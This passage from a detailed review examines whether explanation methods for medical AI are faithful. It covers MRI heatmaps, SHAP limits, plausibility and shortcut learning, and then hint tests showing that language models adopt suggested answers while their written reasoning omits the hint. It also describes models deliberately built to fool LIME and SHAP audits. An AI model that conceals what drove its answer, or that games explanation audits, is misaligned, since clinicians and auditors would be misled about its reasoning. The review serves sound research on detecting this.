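To score a heatmap, the researchers counted the pixels in the lesions, took the same number of the heatmap's brightest pixels, and calculated the share that fell inside the lesions. If the lesions cover 400 pixels and 300 of the brightest 400 are inside them, the score is 75%. For comparison, they scored heatmaps from an untrained network and two filters that detect edges.

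Most of the networks were more than 90% accurate, but their heatmap scores ranged from very good to very poor, even on the 2,371 test images that every network classified correctly. A neurologist therefore can't infer a heatmap's quality from the network's accuracy. The scores also depended on which images the networks were first trained on. Developers often start with a network that has already learned to recognise photographs, because medical scans are scarce. In this experiment, those networks were more accurate than ones first trained on MRI scans, but gave worse heatmaps than MRI-trained networks of equal accuracy.

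Real diseases rarely appear as round or irregular spots, and the scoring also has a weakness. The software multiplied each lesion with the tissue underneath it, so the pixels around a lesion could help the network estimate how bright that tissue would have been without the lesion. Oliveira and colleagues point out that these pixels may act as suppressors. If the network used them, a faithful heatmap would highlight them and score lower.

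Siegel and colleagues avoided artificial lesions by training networks to predict values that depend on a known brain region. They used unaltered scans from 45,760 participants in UK Biobank, a large health study, and chose measurements of a single region, such as the volume of the caudate nucleus. The sizes of brain regions are correlated, so a network could estimate the volume of the hippocampus from the ventricles. The researchers therefore subtracted the value expected from other brain measurements. If a woman's caudate has a volume of 4.2 millilitres and the rest of her brain suggests 3.9, the network has to predict +0.3. When the researchers removed the target region from the scans, the networks' ability to predict these corrected values fell to about zero.

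They also invented two diseases, each defined by a high value in one region and a low value in another. In a further test, they trained a network to estimate the total amount of real white matter lesions, whose positions were known for each person. They then measured how much of each heatmap lay in the right place, whether the right region was among the three brightest, and how often unrelated regions were highlighted.

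Grad-CAM often missed the target altogether. Layer-wise relevance propagation, with the settings researchers usually choose, highlighted large areas unrelated to the task. SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to the scan many times and averages the gradients, was the most reliable method. On ordinary photographs, however, Grad-CAM and relevance propagation did better than SmoothGrad. Siegel and colleagues suspect that the usual propagation rules draw relevance towards sharp borders between fluid and tissue, and that discarding negative contributions distorts the result further.

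The Alzheimer's heatmaps from Böhle and colleagues and from Dyrba and colleagues were made with rules of this kind. Kerstin Ritter, who worked on the study by Böhle and colleagues, is also a senior author of this one, which recommends re-evaluating earlier findings that depend on exactly where the highlighted areas are. The correlation between relevance and hippocampal volume in the two Alzheimer's studies is only limited reassurance, because a shrinking hippocampus leaves more fluid beside it, and a method that only followed the border could therefore produce a correlation too.

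The test is itself open to the objection that some of the brightness outside the target could be faithful. To predict that a caudate is 0.3 millilitres larger than expected, a network has to estimate the expected size, and it may need the rest of the brain to do so. The other regions would then serve the same purpose as the laboratory's control sample. Removing the caudate would still reduce accuracy to zero, because the expected size alone gives no information about the difference. This objection weakens the case against relevance propagation more than the case against Grad-CAM, which often failed to highlight the region that the network certainly needed.

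SmoothGrad's success may not carry over to every diagnostic model either. Most of the networks tested predicted a quantity. When a model instead gives Alzheimer's disease a probability near 100%, small changes in the scan may hardly affect its output, which leaves little gradient to average. Siegel and colleagues did not test transformers, and they warn that SmoothGrad's maps may be less precise for complicated patterns in a single patient.

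*Feature salience* claims more broadly that attribution methods' explanations depend more on a feature's salience than on its information about the task. The borders in brain scans are consistent with this claim. Developers could run a similar experiment on laboratory values with little effort. They would keep real patients' results, calculate an artificial outcome from eGFR and HbA1c alone, train the model to predict it, and check whether SHAP assigns importance to any other input. They would have to allow for inputs that overlap with those two, such as creatinine.

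### Retraining the model and changing the method

Eitel and Ritter studied the stability of heatmaps by training the same network ten times on the same 969 scans, each time from a different random start. The scans came from 344 people in ADNI, 193 with Alzheimer's disease and 151 healthy. The ten networks had a balanced accuracy between 83% and 90%. In the average heatmaps from guided backpropagation, some networks appeared to rely on the hippocampus and others didn't. Several highlighted the cerebellum.

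The researchers then ranked the brain regions for each network by total attribution, by attribution per unit of volume, and by the ratio of attribution in patients to attribution in healthy people. They counted how many of the ten highest-ranked regions each pair of networks shared.

| Method | Total | Per volume | Patients relative to healthy people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 72.6% | 69.0% | 46.4% |
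| Guided backpropagation | 96.6% | 80.6% | 68.6% |
| Relevance propagation | 96.8% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Occlusion | 84.6% | 74.2% | 67.8% |

The near-perfect agreement on totals means little, because large regions such as the white matter rank highest whenever the software sums attribution. The last column is closer to what a neurologist wants to know. In it, the best method repeated about eight of ten regions and the worst fewer than five.

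A second experiment gave a similar result. *Visualization approach to assess the robustness of neural networks* (2019) describes a method that keeps a trained Alzheimer's network fixed and learns a mask that makes it misclassify scans. According to the neuroimaging review, Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues used masks that restored grey matter until the network classified patients as healthy. Retraining the network changed which regions needed restoring, but not its performance.

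Eitel and Ritter prefer methods whose heatmaps change little between runs, but this preference seems mistaken for judging faithfulness. The retrained networks may have learned to recognise the disease in different ways, and faithful heatmaps should then differ too. Relevance propagation was the most stable method in their study, but Siegel and colleagues later found that it highlights unrelated areas. An artefact that follows the contrast of the scan would look much the same in every run. Markus and colleagues count similar explanations for similar cases as part of how understandable an explanation is, separately from its fidelity.

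Instability still matters to clinicians because, if ten equally accurate networks rely on different regions, a heatmap from one of them partly reflects chance differences in training. The heatmap can help in checking that network, but it is a poor guide to Alzheimer's disease.

Explanations of the same network also vary with the method used to produce them, which Krishna and colleagues named the disagreement problem. Siegel and colleagues studied a network that estimates a person's age from an MRI scan, comparing its heatmaps for people with multiple sclerosis and for healthy people. Relevance propagation made the ventricles seem more important in the patients than in the healthy people, while SmoothGrad made them seem less important.

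Siegel and colleagues write that the two results can't both be true, which is right if both methods are meant to show how much the network used the ventricles. But relevance propagation divides up the score, while SmoothGrad measures how the score responds to small changes. Large ventricles could account for much of a patient's estimated age even if slightly larger ones would add nothing to it. A reader who sees one coloured map still can't tell which quantity it shows, and a researcher who tries several methods can publish the map that best fits her theory.

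### Models built to mislead

Tests that alter a model's inputs assume that the model treats altered and real records alike. Slack and colleagues built biased models that treated them differently, and LIME and SHAP did not reveal the bias.

A dishonest developer could do the same with the kidney model. Suppose the model sets real patients' risk according to their postcode. LIME and SHAP mostly run the model on artificial records, many of which don't resemble any real patient's. The developer adds a second program that recognises these records and sends them to an ordinary model that uses creatinine and haemoglobin. The explanation then lists creatinine and haemoglobin and gives the postcode almost no weight. A deletion test may wrongly support this explanation, because it also uses artificial records.

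A hospital could catch the deception by comparing real patients with similar laboratory results who live in different places. If their scores differ sharply, the explanation is wrong. Few developers are likely to cheat this way, but the example matters for audits, where the company supplying the model may have a reason to hide something. *Feature salience* cites work by Dombrowski and colleagues as further evidence that people can manipulate attributions.

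### The impossibility theorem

SHAP cannot answer some questions even when its values are calculated exactly and the model is not designed to mislead. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a user can tell from an attribution how a model would respond if an input changed slightly.

Three hypothetical models use only creatinine, and each gives a risk of 0.10 at a creatinine of 70 and 0.80 at 200. In the first, the risk reaches 0.80 at 150 and stays there. In the second, it rises in a straight line from 70 upwards. In the third, it reaches 0.90 at 150 and then declines, perhaps because few training patients had higher values. When a patient at 200 is compared with one at 70, SHAP and integrated gradients give creatinine +0.70 in all three models. But if the patient's creatinine rises to 210, the risk stays at 0.80 in the first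 model, rises to about 0.85 in the second and falls to 0.78 in the third. A clinician who sees only the +0.70 can't tell which will happen.

The theorem generalises this example under four conditions:

- The attributions and the average prediction add up to the patient's prediction, as they do in SHAP (completeness).
- If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, an input's attribution depends only on its own function (linearity).
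- The input can vary continuously around the patient's value, and the background sample includes values outside the range that the user is asking about.
- The model comes from a class rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that range with simple straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size usually qualify.

Suppose a user has a rule for deciding from the attribution whether the risk will rise or fall. Bilodeau and colleagues measure its sensitivity and specificity on the hardest models of each kind, and prove that

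$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss already reaches this limit, with a sensitivity and specificity of 50% each. The proof constructs two models with the same attribution, one rising and one falling. Any rule based on the attribution must give the same answer for both, so it will be wrong about one of them. The same argument applies to whether the model responds to the input at all, which is what a hospital checks when it looks for a shortcut.

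This worst-case result shows that misleading models exist, but training on real patients might rarely produce them. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the problem is wider. They prove that the sign of the attribution is wrong at least a quarter of the time for a family of simple curves with randomly chosen coefficients. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range, and compared the networks' responses with what the attributions suggested. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every case.

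None of the eight datasets was clinical, and the image tests treated each pixel as a separate input. A neurologist looks at regions, so the response to one pixel is a poor test of whether a heatmap highlights the right region. The results for tables of numbers are more relevant to the kidney model. On those tables, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better than guessing.

These three methods fall outside the theorem because they describe the model's behaviour for inputs close to the patient's. A gradient is reliable for a small enough change in the inputs but can fail for a larger one. Conditional Shapley values also fall outside the theorem when inputs are correlated, because they can credit an input that the model ignores, which breaks the linearity condition. Very simple models are exempt too, since all the methods recover the behaviour of a plain weighted sum. The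 output of a decision-tree model changes in steps, so these models don't strictly meet the last condition, though a large collection of trees can come close to the same curves.

The theorem also does not invalidate SHAP values as explanations of the difference between two predictions. In all three creatinine models, +0.70 correctly explains why this patient's risk is higher than the comparison patient's. The mistake is to read it as a forecast of what a change in creatinine would do.

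*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different limit, for much simpler functions with a single group of correlated inputs. It also shows that attributions to whole groups can succeed where attributions to single inputs fail. For the kidney model, a group attribution would show creatinine and eGFR together as one bar.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing how a model responds to a change by making the change and running the model again. They prove that this works if the output can't change too abruptly, although it can take many runs. In their example, a test of whether a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark needs about 20,000 runs to reach a sensitivity above 90% with no false alarms. Testing the response to one laboratory value takes far fewer. The software could calculate the patient's risk at twenty creatinine levels and plot the curve, which would make the three models easy to tell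 apart.

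## Plausibility, and why a convincing explanation can accompany a wrong prediction

A diagnosis can be wrong even when its explanation passes these tests. A faithful heatmap shows which part of the brain scan the MRI model used, but the model may have misinterpreted that part.

Take a healthy man of 82 whose scan gets a probability of 0.74 for Alzheimer's disease. The heatmap is bright over both hippocampi, and his neurologist reasons in four steps:

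1. The heatmap highlights the hippocampus, which shrinks in Alzheimer's disease.
2. The model therefore relied on the hippocampus.
3. It therefore judged the hippocampus correctly.
4. She can therefore trust the prediction.

The first step is true, but a heatmap can easily meet this standard. The dementia heatmaps described earlier were also bright in several other regions, and a neurologist could connect any of those regions with the disease. If a third of the brain counted as plausible, a heatmap whose brightest spot was placed at random would look plausible one time in three.

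Researchers' choice of images can also make a plausible heatmap likely. Al-bakri, Wan Bejuri and colleagues (2025), in *A Hybrid Explainable AI Framework (HXAI) for Accurate and Interpretable Diagnosis*, used only middle slices of the brain, which show the ventricles clearly. They write that focusing on the ventricles ensures "that the highlighted regions are medically significant". But on a slice chosen to show the ventricles, a coarse Grad-CAM map is likely to cover them whatever the network has learned. Ventricles also enlarge in healthy old age, so the man of 82 could get the same heatmap as a patient.

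The second step fails if the heatmap is unfaithful, for example because the method highlights the border between fluid and tissue. The third can fail even if the heatmap is faithful. The hippocampus shrinks with normal ageing. If most of the healthy people in the training data were under 75, the model may treat a volume that is normal at 82 as a sign of disease. The heatmap shows that the hippocampus raised the score, but not what the model compared it with.

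The fourth step can fail even if the model is right that the man's hippocampus is small for his age. Epilepsy and other dementias can shrink the hippocampus too, and some people have always had a small one. His memory tests are normal, but the model never received them.

### How much a plausible explanation should raise confidence

A plausible explanation can still be useful evidence if right predictions are more likely than wrong ones to have one. Suppose a model is right for 850 of 1,000 patients, and plausible explanations accompany 90% of its right predictions (765 patients) and 80% of its wrong ones (120 patients). The model is then right for 765 of the 885 patients with a plausible explanation, or 86.4%. Seeing such an explanation should therefore barely change a neurologist's confidence from the original 85%.

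If only 30% of the wrong predictions have a plausible explanation, the same calculation gives 765 out of 810, or 94.4%.

| Wrong predictions with a plausible explanation | Chance the model is right if the explanation is plausible | Chance the model is right if it is implausible |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 86.4% | 73.9% |
| 30% | 94.4% | 44.7% |

In the second row, an implausible explanation is more informative than a plausible one, because it means the model is more likely wrong than right.

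The general rule uses odds, the number of right predictions for each wrong one:

$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{P(\text{plausible}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{plausible}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

Before the explanation is seen, the odds that a prediction is right are 850 to 150, or 5.67. A plausible explanation multiplies those odds by 1.125 in the first case and by 3 in the second. How often right predictions have a plausible explanation matters only relative to how often wrong ones do.

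Making explanations look better can therefore make them less informative. Suppose developers replace the method in the second row with one that gives plausible heatmaps for 99% of right predictions and 90% of wrong ones. Clinicians would probably prefer the new heatmaps, but the chance that the model is right when its heatmap is plausible would drop from 94.4% to 86.2%.

The neurologist also has the model's score. Wrong predictions often have scores close to the cut-off, so if heatmaps simply look more convincing when the score is high, she learns nothing from them that she couldn't learn from the score. A good study would compare the heatmaps for right and wrong predictions with similar scores.

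### Heatmaps of right and wrong predictions

Few studies have compared the two groups. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022) did so in *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, using networks that classified gliomas, a type of brain tumour, as lower or high grade. The networks were right about 88% of the time. The researchers produced heatmaps with 16 methods, including most of those described earlier, and measured plausibility by how much of each heatmap's brightness lay inside the tumour. Each patient had four types of MRI image, and they gave more weight to the types in which the tumour mattered more to the network.

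For 12 of the 16 methods, these scores differed significantly between right and wrong predictions, but the two groups overlapped so much that the researchers doubt clinicians would notice the difference. A difference can be statistically significant but too small to be useful, as the one between 90% and 80% in the first example would be in a large enough study.

The group then made this comparison a formal requirement in *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2022). The requirement, called informative plausibility, is that explanations should look plausible when the model is right and implausible when it is wrong. The 16 methods failed it when tested on two medical imaging tasks. Weina Jin and co-authors returned to the results in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023). *Why is plausibility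 surprisingly problematic* reports no statistical differences in plausibility between right and wrong predictions in two tasks, but also cites correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4 between plausibility and the quality of the tumour predictions. These findings are hard to reconcile, perhaps partly because there were few errors. A later analysis of the tumour data used 370 predictions from five networks on the same 74 test cases, and at the reported accuracy only about 39 of those predictions were wrong.

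The task probably explains part of the failure. The evidence for either a lower-grade or a high-grade tumour lies inside the tumour, so a heatmap that covers it looks plausible whichever grade the network chooses. Alzheimer's disease has the same problem, since a neurologist would look at the hippocampus both to detect the disease and to rule it out. The heatmap's location helps expose an error mainly when the model relied on something outside the relevant anatomy, such as a chest drain.

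Clinicians also disagree about what is plausible. In the first tumour study, six neurosurgeons rated how closely the heatmaps matched their own judgement. Their agreement was 0.16 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a heatmap's plausibility depended heavily on who rated it.

### The case against plausibility as a goal

Plausibility is nevertheless a popular way to judge explanations. Jin and her co-authors cite a review that found 181 papers on new explanation methods with a quantitative evaluation. Of these, 68 measured plausibility, more than measured any of the other eleven criteria. More recently, *Unifying VXAI* (2025) found plausibility in most authors' lists of what an explanation should achieve, and *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) scores medical heatmaps partly by their overlap with the region an expert would expect them to highlight.

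Jin and her co-authors argue that researchers should stop using plausibility to choose or improve explanation methods. When a colleague gives good reasons for a diagnosis, the diagnosis is usually more likely to be right, and people expect the same of a model. But the usual methods do nothing to link plausible explanations to correct predictions. If developers keep the model fixed and choose the method with the most plausible heatmaps, they will also make the heatmaps of wrong predictions more plausible. In the tumour data, methods with higher average plausibility produced more convincing explanations of wrong predictions. This result is partly built in, since a method that raises every plausibility score also raises those of wrong predictions, but the argument rests on that same fact.

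They also prove a result about clinicians and models working together. Suppose a clinician is right 80% of the time alone and the model 85%. She accepts the model's prediction when its explanation is plausible and otherwise relies on her own judgement. If 90% of explanations are plausible, for right and wrong predictions alike, her accuracy is 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 80%, or 84.5%. This is a weighted average of the two accuracies, so it can't exceed the 85% she would get by always following the model.

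If plausible explanations accompany 90% of right predictions but only 30% of wrong ones, she accepts 810 predictions per 1,000 patients, of which 765 are right, and decides the other 190 cases herself. At 80% accuracy, she gets 152 of those right, which brings the total to 91.7%, higher than she or the system would achieve alone. With the less informative explanations from the first example, the total is only 85.7%.

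These figures hold only if she is as accurate on the cases the model gets wrong as on those it gets right, but the same scans are often hard for both. If she were right on only half of the model's errors, and still on 80% of cases overall, the 91.7% would fall to 89.0%. The figures also leave out that she may recognise which scans she finds difficult. By following the model only on those, she could be more accurate than either she or the model would be alone, without any explanation.

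There is some evidence that doctors follow plausible explanations. Jin and her co-authors analysed a study in which 35 neurosurgeons graded tumours, first alone and then with the model's prediction and a heatmap. Surgeons rated the explanation's plausibility 6.45 out of 10 on average when their final answer agreed with the model's, and 3.82 when it didn't. The researchers adjusted for how easy each scan was and concluded that plausible explanations increase agreement. However, a surgeon who had already reached the model's answer would probably also find that the heatmap matched her judgement, so agreement may have caused some of the high ratings.

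*Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that an explanation must be plausible to be useful, because people need plausibility to make sense of it and can't use an explanation they don't understand. Jin and her co-authors offer a counterexample, a model that tells bees from flies by looking at the flower. A heatmap over the petals is confusing on its own, but adding a sentence that names the flower makes the model's reasoning clear, though still implausible. Likewise, the kidney model's reliance on "LOC_14" becomes clear but remains implausible once someone tells the nephrologist what the code means.

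The case against choosing explanation methods by plausibility seems strong. It is weaker against training the model itself to use the anatomy that doctors use, and Jin and her co-authors accept that such training may improve the model's predictions.

### Shortcuts that an explanation may not reveal

Anyone can recognise the flower and the clinic code as shortcuts once they are named. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee described a well-known medical example in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021). Developers had trained COVID-19 models on chest X-rays that came from different sources for infected and uninfected patients. A model could do well by recognising the source, for instance from lettering at the edge of the image, and performance fell on X-rays from other hospitals. Heatmaps helped to reveal the shortcut because they highlighted lettering, which doctors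 don't use to diagnose pneumonia.

A shortcut that looks like anatomy is harder to find. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) studied software that removes the skull from a brain scan, a common step before training. They used 990 scans from 159 people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from 201 healthy people of similar age and sex. They kept all of each person's scans in the same part of the data.

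The researchers trained the same type of network on eight versions of the scans. They used software to remove the skull from half of the versions. In some, they also converted the shades of grey to pure black and white, using one of three brightness thresholds. At the lowest threshold, most of the brain turned white, so the scans without a skull showed little more than the brain's outline.

| Version of the scan | Accuracy with the skull | Accuracy without the skull |
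|---|---|---|
| Shades of grey | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Black and white, lowest threshold | about 63% | 78.1% |
| Black and white, middle threshold | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Black and white, highest threshold | 78.0% | 81.6% |

Removing the skull from the images raised accuracy by about ten percentage points. Then removing nearly all the detail inside the brain lowered it by less than four. The heatmaps were brightest along the edge of the brain. Tinauer and colleagues conclude that the networks relied largely on the contour that skull-stripping creates. They compare this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people around it. A neurologist could easily mistake the bright edge for thinning of the cortex, a real sign of the disease.

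The heatmaps are weak evidence because the researchers used a form of relevance propagation that Siegel and colleagues suspect of favouring sharp borders. The results from the black-and-white scans are better evidence because they don't depend on a heatmap. They show that a network can reach almost this accuracy from an outline alone, though a network given the full scan might still use other information.

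The outline also may not be a shortcut at all. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, which changes its shape, and Tinauer and colleagues themselves describe brain volume as a well-established feature. The outline is a shortcut only to the extent that it reflects how the skull-stripping software cuts around the brain. One test would be to process the same scans with different skull-stripping software. If accuracy fell sharply, the network would have learned something about the software as well as the disease.

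Tinauer and colleagues suspected skull-stripping from the start, but a hospital usually won't know what to suspect. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models known to rely on an artificial shortcut and tested whether explanations would reveal it to someone who didn't know about it. They tried attributions, explanations based on concepts, and lists of the most influential training examples. None was effective, especially when the shortcut was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Blur is a particular concern for brain scans because patients with dementia may move more in the scanner, and a heatmap can't show blur that affects the whole image.

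The study also found false alarms, in which attributions suggested that a model relied on a shortcut when it didn't. A hospital that trusted these attributions could reject a good model.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some methods may detect unknown shortcuts. Both papers compare explanations of models that use a shortcut with those of models that don't. This is a sensible way to test a method, but a hospital that has bought one model has nothing to compare it with. Results are mixed even when researchers know the shortcut. Jin and her co-authors cite a study of chest X-rays in which only two of six methods were highly sensitive to a planted shortcut.

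### Faithful explanations that look wrong

A correct explanation can also make a good model seem to rely on a shortcut if the model uses a suppressor variable, such as the laboratory control sample described earlier. Head size is a natural example in brain scans.

People with larger heads tend to have larger hippocampi. Suppose that a healthy hippocampus has a volume in millilitres of 2.5 times the volume of the head in litres. A woman with a head volume of 1.2 litres and a man with one of 1.6 litres each have a hippocampus of 3.0 millilitres. Hers is exactly the expected size, but his should be 4.0, so he has lost a quarter of it. A good model calculates

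$$\text{tissue lost}=2.5\times\text{head volume}-\text{hippocampal volume}$$

Head volume is the same on average in patients and healthy people, so it can't predict the disease by itself. But without head volume, the model couldn't tell these two people apart. A faithful heatmap of the man's scan might therefore be bright along the skull as well as over the hippocampus. His neurologist could reasonably suspect a fault and reject a correct diagnosis.

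A bright rim around the brain could come from a shortcut, from real thinning of the cortex or from a useful correction for head size. Developers can start to tell these apart by testing whether the suspicious input predicts the diagnosis on its own. If head size alone does no better than guessing but removing it makes the full model worse, head size is probably a suppressor. If it predicts the diagnosis well by itself, they should find out whether this is because of the disease or the way they collected the scans.

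Scoring explanations by plausibility penalises the faithful heatmap in this example. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) makes the same objection to any score based on prior medical knowledge, because that knowledge is independent of the model and may not match how the model works.

### Single patients and audits

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, is the best-known case against relying on such explanations. They argue that current methods can't be trusted to justify a decision about an individual patient. The brightest part of a heatmap often contains both relevant and irrelevant anatomy, so the clinician has to supply the reason it mattered and will tend to choose one that makes medical sense. They would prefer hospitals to rely on thorough testing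 of the model in different groups of patients.

This argument applies well to the 82-year-old man. Unlike his heatmap, a test of the model on several hundred healthy people over 80 could show whether it often mistakes normal ageing for disease.

Critics largely agree with the usual defence of explanations, that they help developers audit a model. The 2021 paper allows for this use, and Afroogh and colleagues, including Ghassemi, accept that explanation tools are useful for debugging. They object to using explanations to win the trust of clinicians and other users, and want experts to verify the model's predictions against real outcomes instead.

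Unreliable explanations do less harm in an audit than in a consultation. A developer can look at hundreds of heatmaps and notice that many are bright in the same corner, even if each one is noisy. She can then cover that corner, retrain the network or collect scans from another hospital, and if the lead is false, she loses some time. The neurologist has one heatmap and can't retrain the network, and if she follows a false lead, her patient may get the wrong diagnosis.

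Adebayo and colleagues' findings limit this reply, since developers can also overlook a shortcut they don't suspect. Finding nothing odd in the heatmaps is therefore poor evidence that the model is sound. Audits work best when a heatmap suggests a specific fault that a further experiment can confirm, as the black-and-white scans did for the outline of the brain.

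## Explanations written by language models

When a heatmap is bright over the hippocampus, the neurologist still has to guess what the model detected there. A language model can give a reason in words. Language models are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to continue a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and many newer ones also accept images. For the patient whose scan got a probability of 0.74, one might write: "Both hippocampi are smaller than expected at this age, and the family reports two years of memory loss, so Alzheimer's disease is likely."

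The neurologist can check the claims about the patient, such as the size of the hippocampi. But the word "so" also suggests that the model gave its answer because of these findings, and she can't check that by reading the text.

### Three texts that look the same on the screen

The sentence about the hippocampi could be a chain of thought, which is reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Each new token depends on all the text before it, so the reasoning becomes part of the input for the answer and can be a cause of it. But the model also has the scan and the notes, and it may get the answer directly from them, in calculations that the text doesn't record.

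A language model's explanation could be a rationale written after it has given its diagnosis, in which case the explanation can't have caused the diagnosis. It may happen to describe the cause correctly, but if the model had answered "healthy", the same request would probably have produced an argument that the patient was healthy.

A language model can also write the explanation for another model's output. It then has only the information that developers pass on, such as the patient's data, the predicted probability and a list of attributions. At best it repeats the attributions correctly, and it can add textbook reasons that the diagnostic model never used. *DiagnoLLM* (2025), for example, uses a language model to write reports on a separate network's predictions of Alzheimer's disease. One report covers an 80-year-old patient who doesn't carry the risk variant of the APOE gene and has a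 predicted probability of 0.10. It lists the key features as the patient's age, raised homocysteine (an amino acid in the blood), LDL cholesterol and five hours of sleep a night. Doctors usually count old age, raised homocysteine and short sleep as risk factors, so these features don't explain why the probability is low.

Commercial products make these distinctions even harder to see. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users a summary of the reasoning instead of the reasoning itself.

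### The hint test

Researchers usually test the faithfulness of written reasoning by giving the model a reason for its answer that they control. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a typical procedure:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its reasoning and answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C."
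3. Keep only the questions where the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the new reasoning mentions the hint.

If the model switches its answer on 60 questions and its reasoning mentions the hint on 15 of them, its score is 25%. On the other 45, the reasoning gives medical grounds for an answer that the model probably chose because of the professor's hint. Some of those switches may have had another cause, since some models change their answers between runs without any hint.

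Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they showed that biasing features such as suggested answers influenced models whose reasoning never mentioned them. The paper also cites a 2025 Anthropic study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned influential hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young ran the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions from general and scientific exams. The rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and a model's family and training method predicted them better than its size did. The rates also depend on how a mention is judged. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

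*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, with a hint added ("The correct answer is option B"). When the hint was wrong, GPT-5 chose the hinted answer 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these runs, but GPT-5's and Gemini's almost never did. The researchers searched for mentions using a fixed set of phrases, so they may have missed subtle ones.

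A user who types in the correct answer is arguably giving the model an instruction, so it is not surprising that the model follows it. It is more worrying that the model doesn't mention the user's answer in its explanation. A referral letter that says "probable Alzheimer's disease" is also a hint. If the model adopts that diagnosis and then describes only the scan, the neurologist will think she has an independent second opinion, although the model has only repeated the diagnosis in the letter.

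*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) compares two kinds of misleading context, a suggested answer and a fabricated clinical finding. The table covers the response the user reads, not the reasoning before it.

| | R1-14B | OSS-120B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses that don't mention the suggested answer | 73% | 93% | 87% |
| Share of these that chose it anyway | 88% | 72% | 61% |
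| Responses that don't mention the fabricated finding | 10% | 54% | 52% |
| Share of these that chose the answer it pointed to | 9% | 15% | 2% |

About half of GPT-5.4's responses (61% of 87%, or 53%) adopted the suggested answer without mentioning it. When a response left out the fabricated finding, however, the model had usually ignored it. A clinician who reads a response that doesn't mention the referral letter therefore can't tell whether the letter influenced the answer.

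The reasoning before the response omitted the misleading information much less often, only 2% to 19% of the time. Young found a similar gap, with keyword searches detecting the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning texts and 28.6% of final answers. He suggests that models suppress the information, but a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Commercial products tend to hide the reasoning, although it is more informative than the final answer.

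*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. In Markus and colleagues' terms, an explanation can be sound without being complete. Suppose the hint, a professor's opinion, made the model look again at the patient's urine albumin, and that result then determined the answer. Reasoning that mentions only the albumin would be accurate but incomplete. A low score for mentioning hints shows that the text leaves out an influence, which matters a great deal to someone looking for bias, but it doesn't show that the reasons in the text had no effect.

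### Changing the evidence or the reasoning

Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasons affected its answer by removing the information those reasons rely on. Afolabi and colleagues had each model quote the words in the question that supported each step of its reasoning. They then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer.

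Overlapping evidence can explain part of this, as it can in deletion tests on laboratory values. Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing one step at a time gives only a lower bound on the influence of the reasoning.

They also report that deletions improved predictions more often than they harmed them, which they take as a sign of unfaithfulness. This seems to mistake a higher rate for a higher count. GPT-5 answered 92 questions correctly and 8 incorrectly. The reported figures imply that deletions changed roughly 5% of the right answers to wrong ones, or about five questions, and corrected roughly 33% of the wrong answers, or about three. Accuracy fell slightly for all three models.

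In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed clinical details instead of deleting them, by swapping the patient's age or sex, reversing a negation or turning "mild" into "severe". In 72.9% of cases, the reasoning didn't reflect the change and the answer stayed the same. For example, when they changed "acute" to "chronic" in a question about preventing mountain sickness, Llama-3.1-8B's reasoning was still about the acute form.

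Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and judged the original answer still defensible for 98.5% of them, so keeping it was usually reasonable. The fault is in reasoning that ignores the new detail, though this is harmless when the detail doesn't matter. A second experiment gives stronger evidence that these models' written reasoning contributed little to their answers on exam questions. When the researchers cut, reordered or altered the reasoning and had the models continue from there, accuracy barely changed. Accuracy also didn't fall when they stopped asking for step-by-step reasoning. Most of the 14 models were small or are now old, though, and newer ones may depend more on written reasoning, especially for problems they can't answer directly.

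A changed answer would be ambiguous too. If replacing "small hippocampus" with "normal hippocampus" in the reasoning changes the answer, the model may have relied on that step, or it may follow whatever text it receives. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) warns that earlier versions of this test didn't distinguish between these two possibilities.

### Right answers with wrong findings

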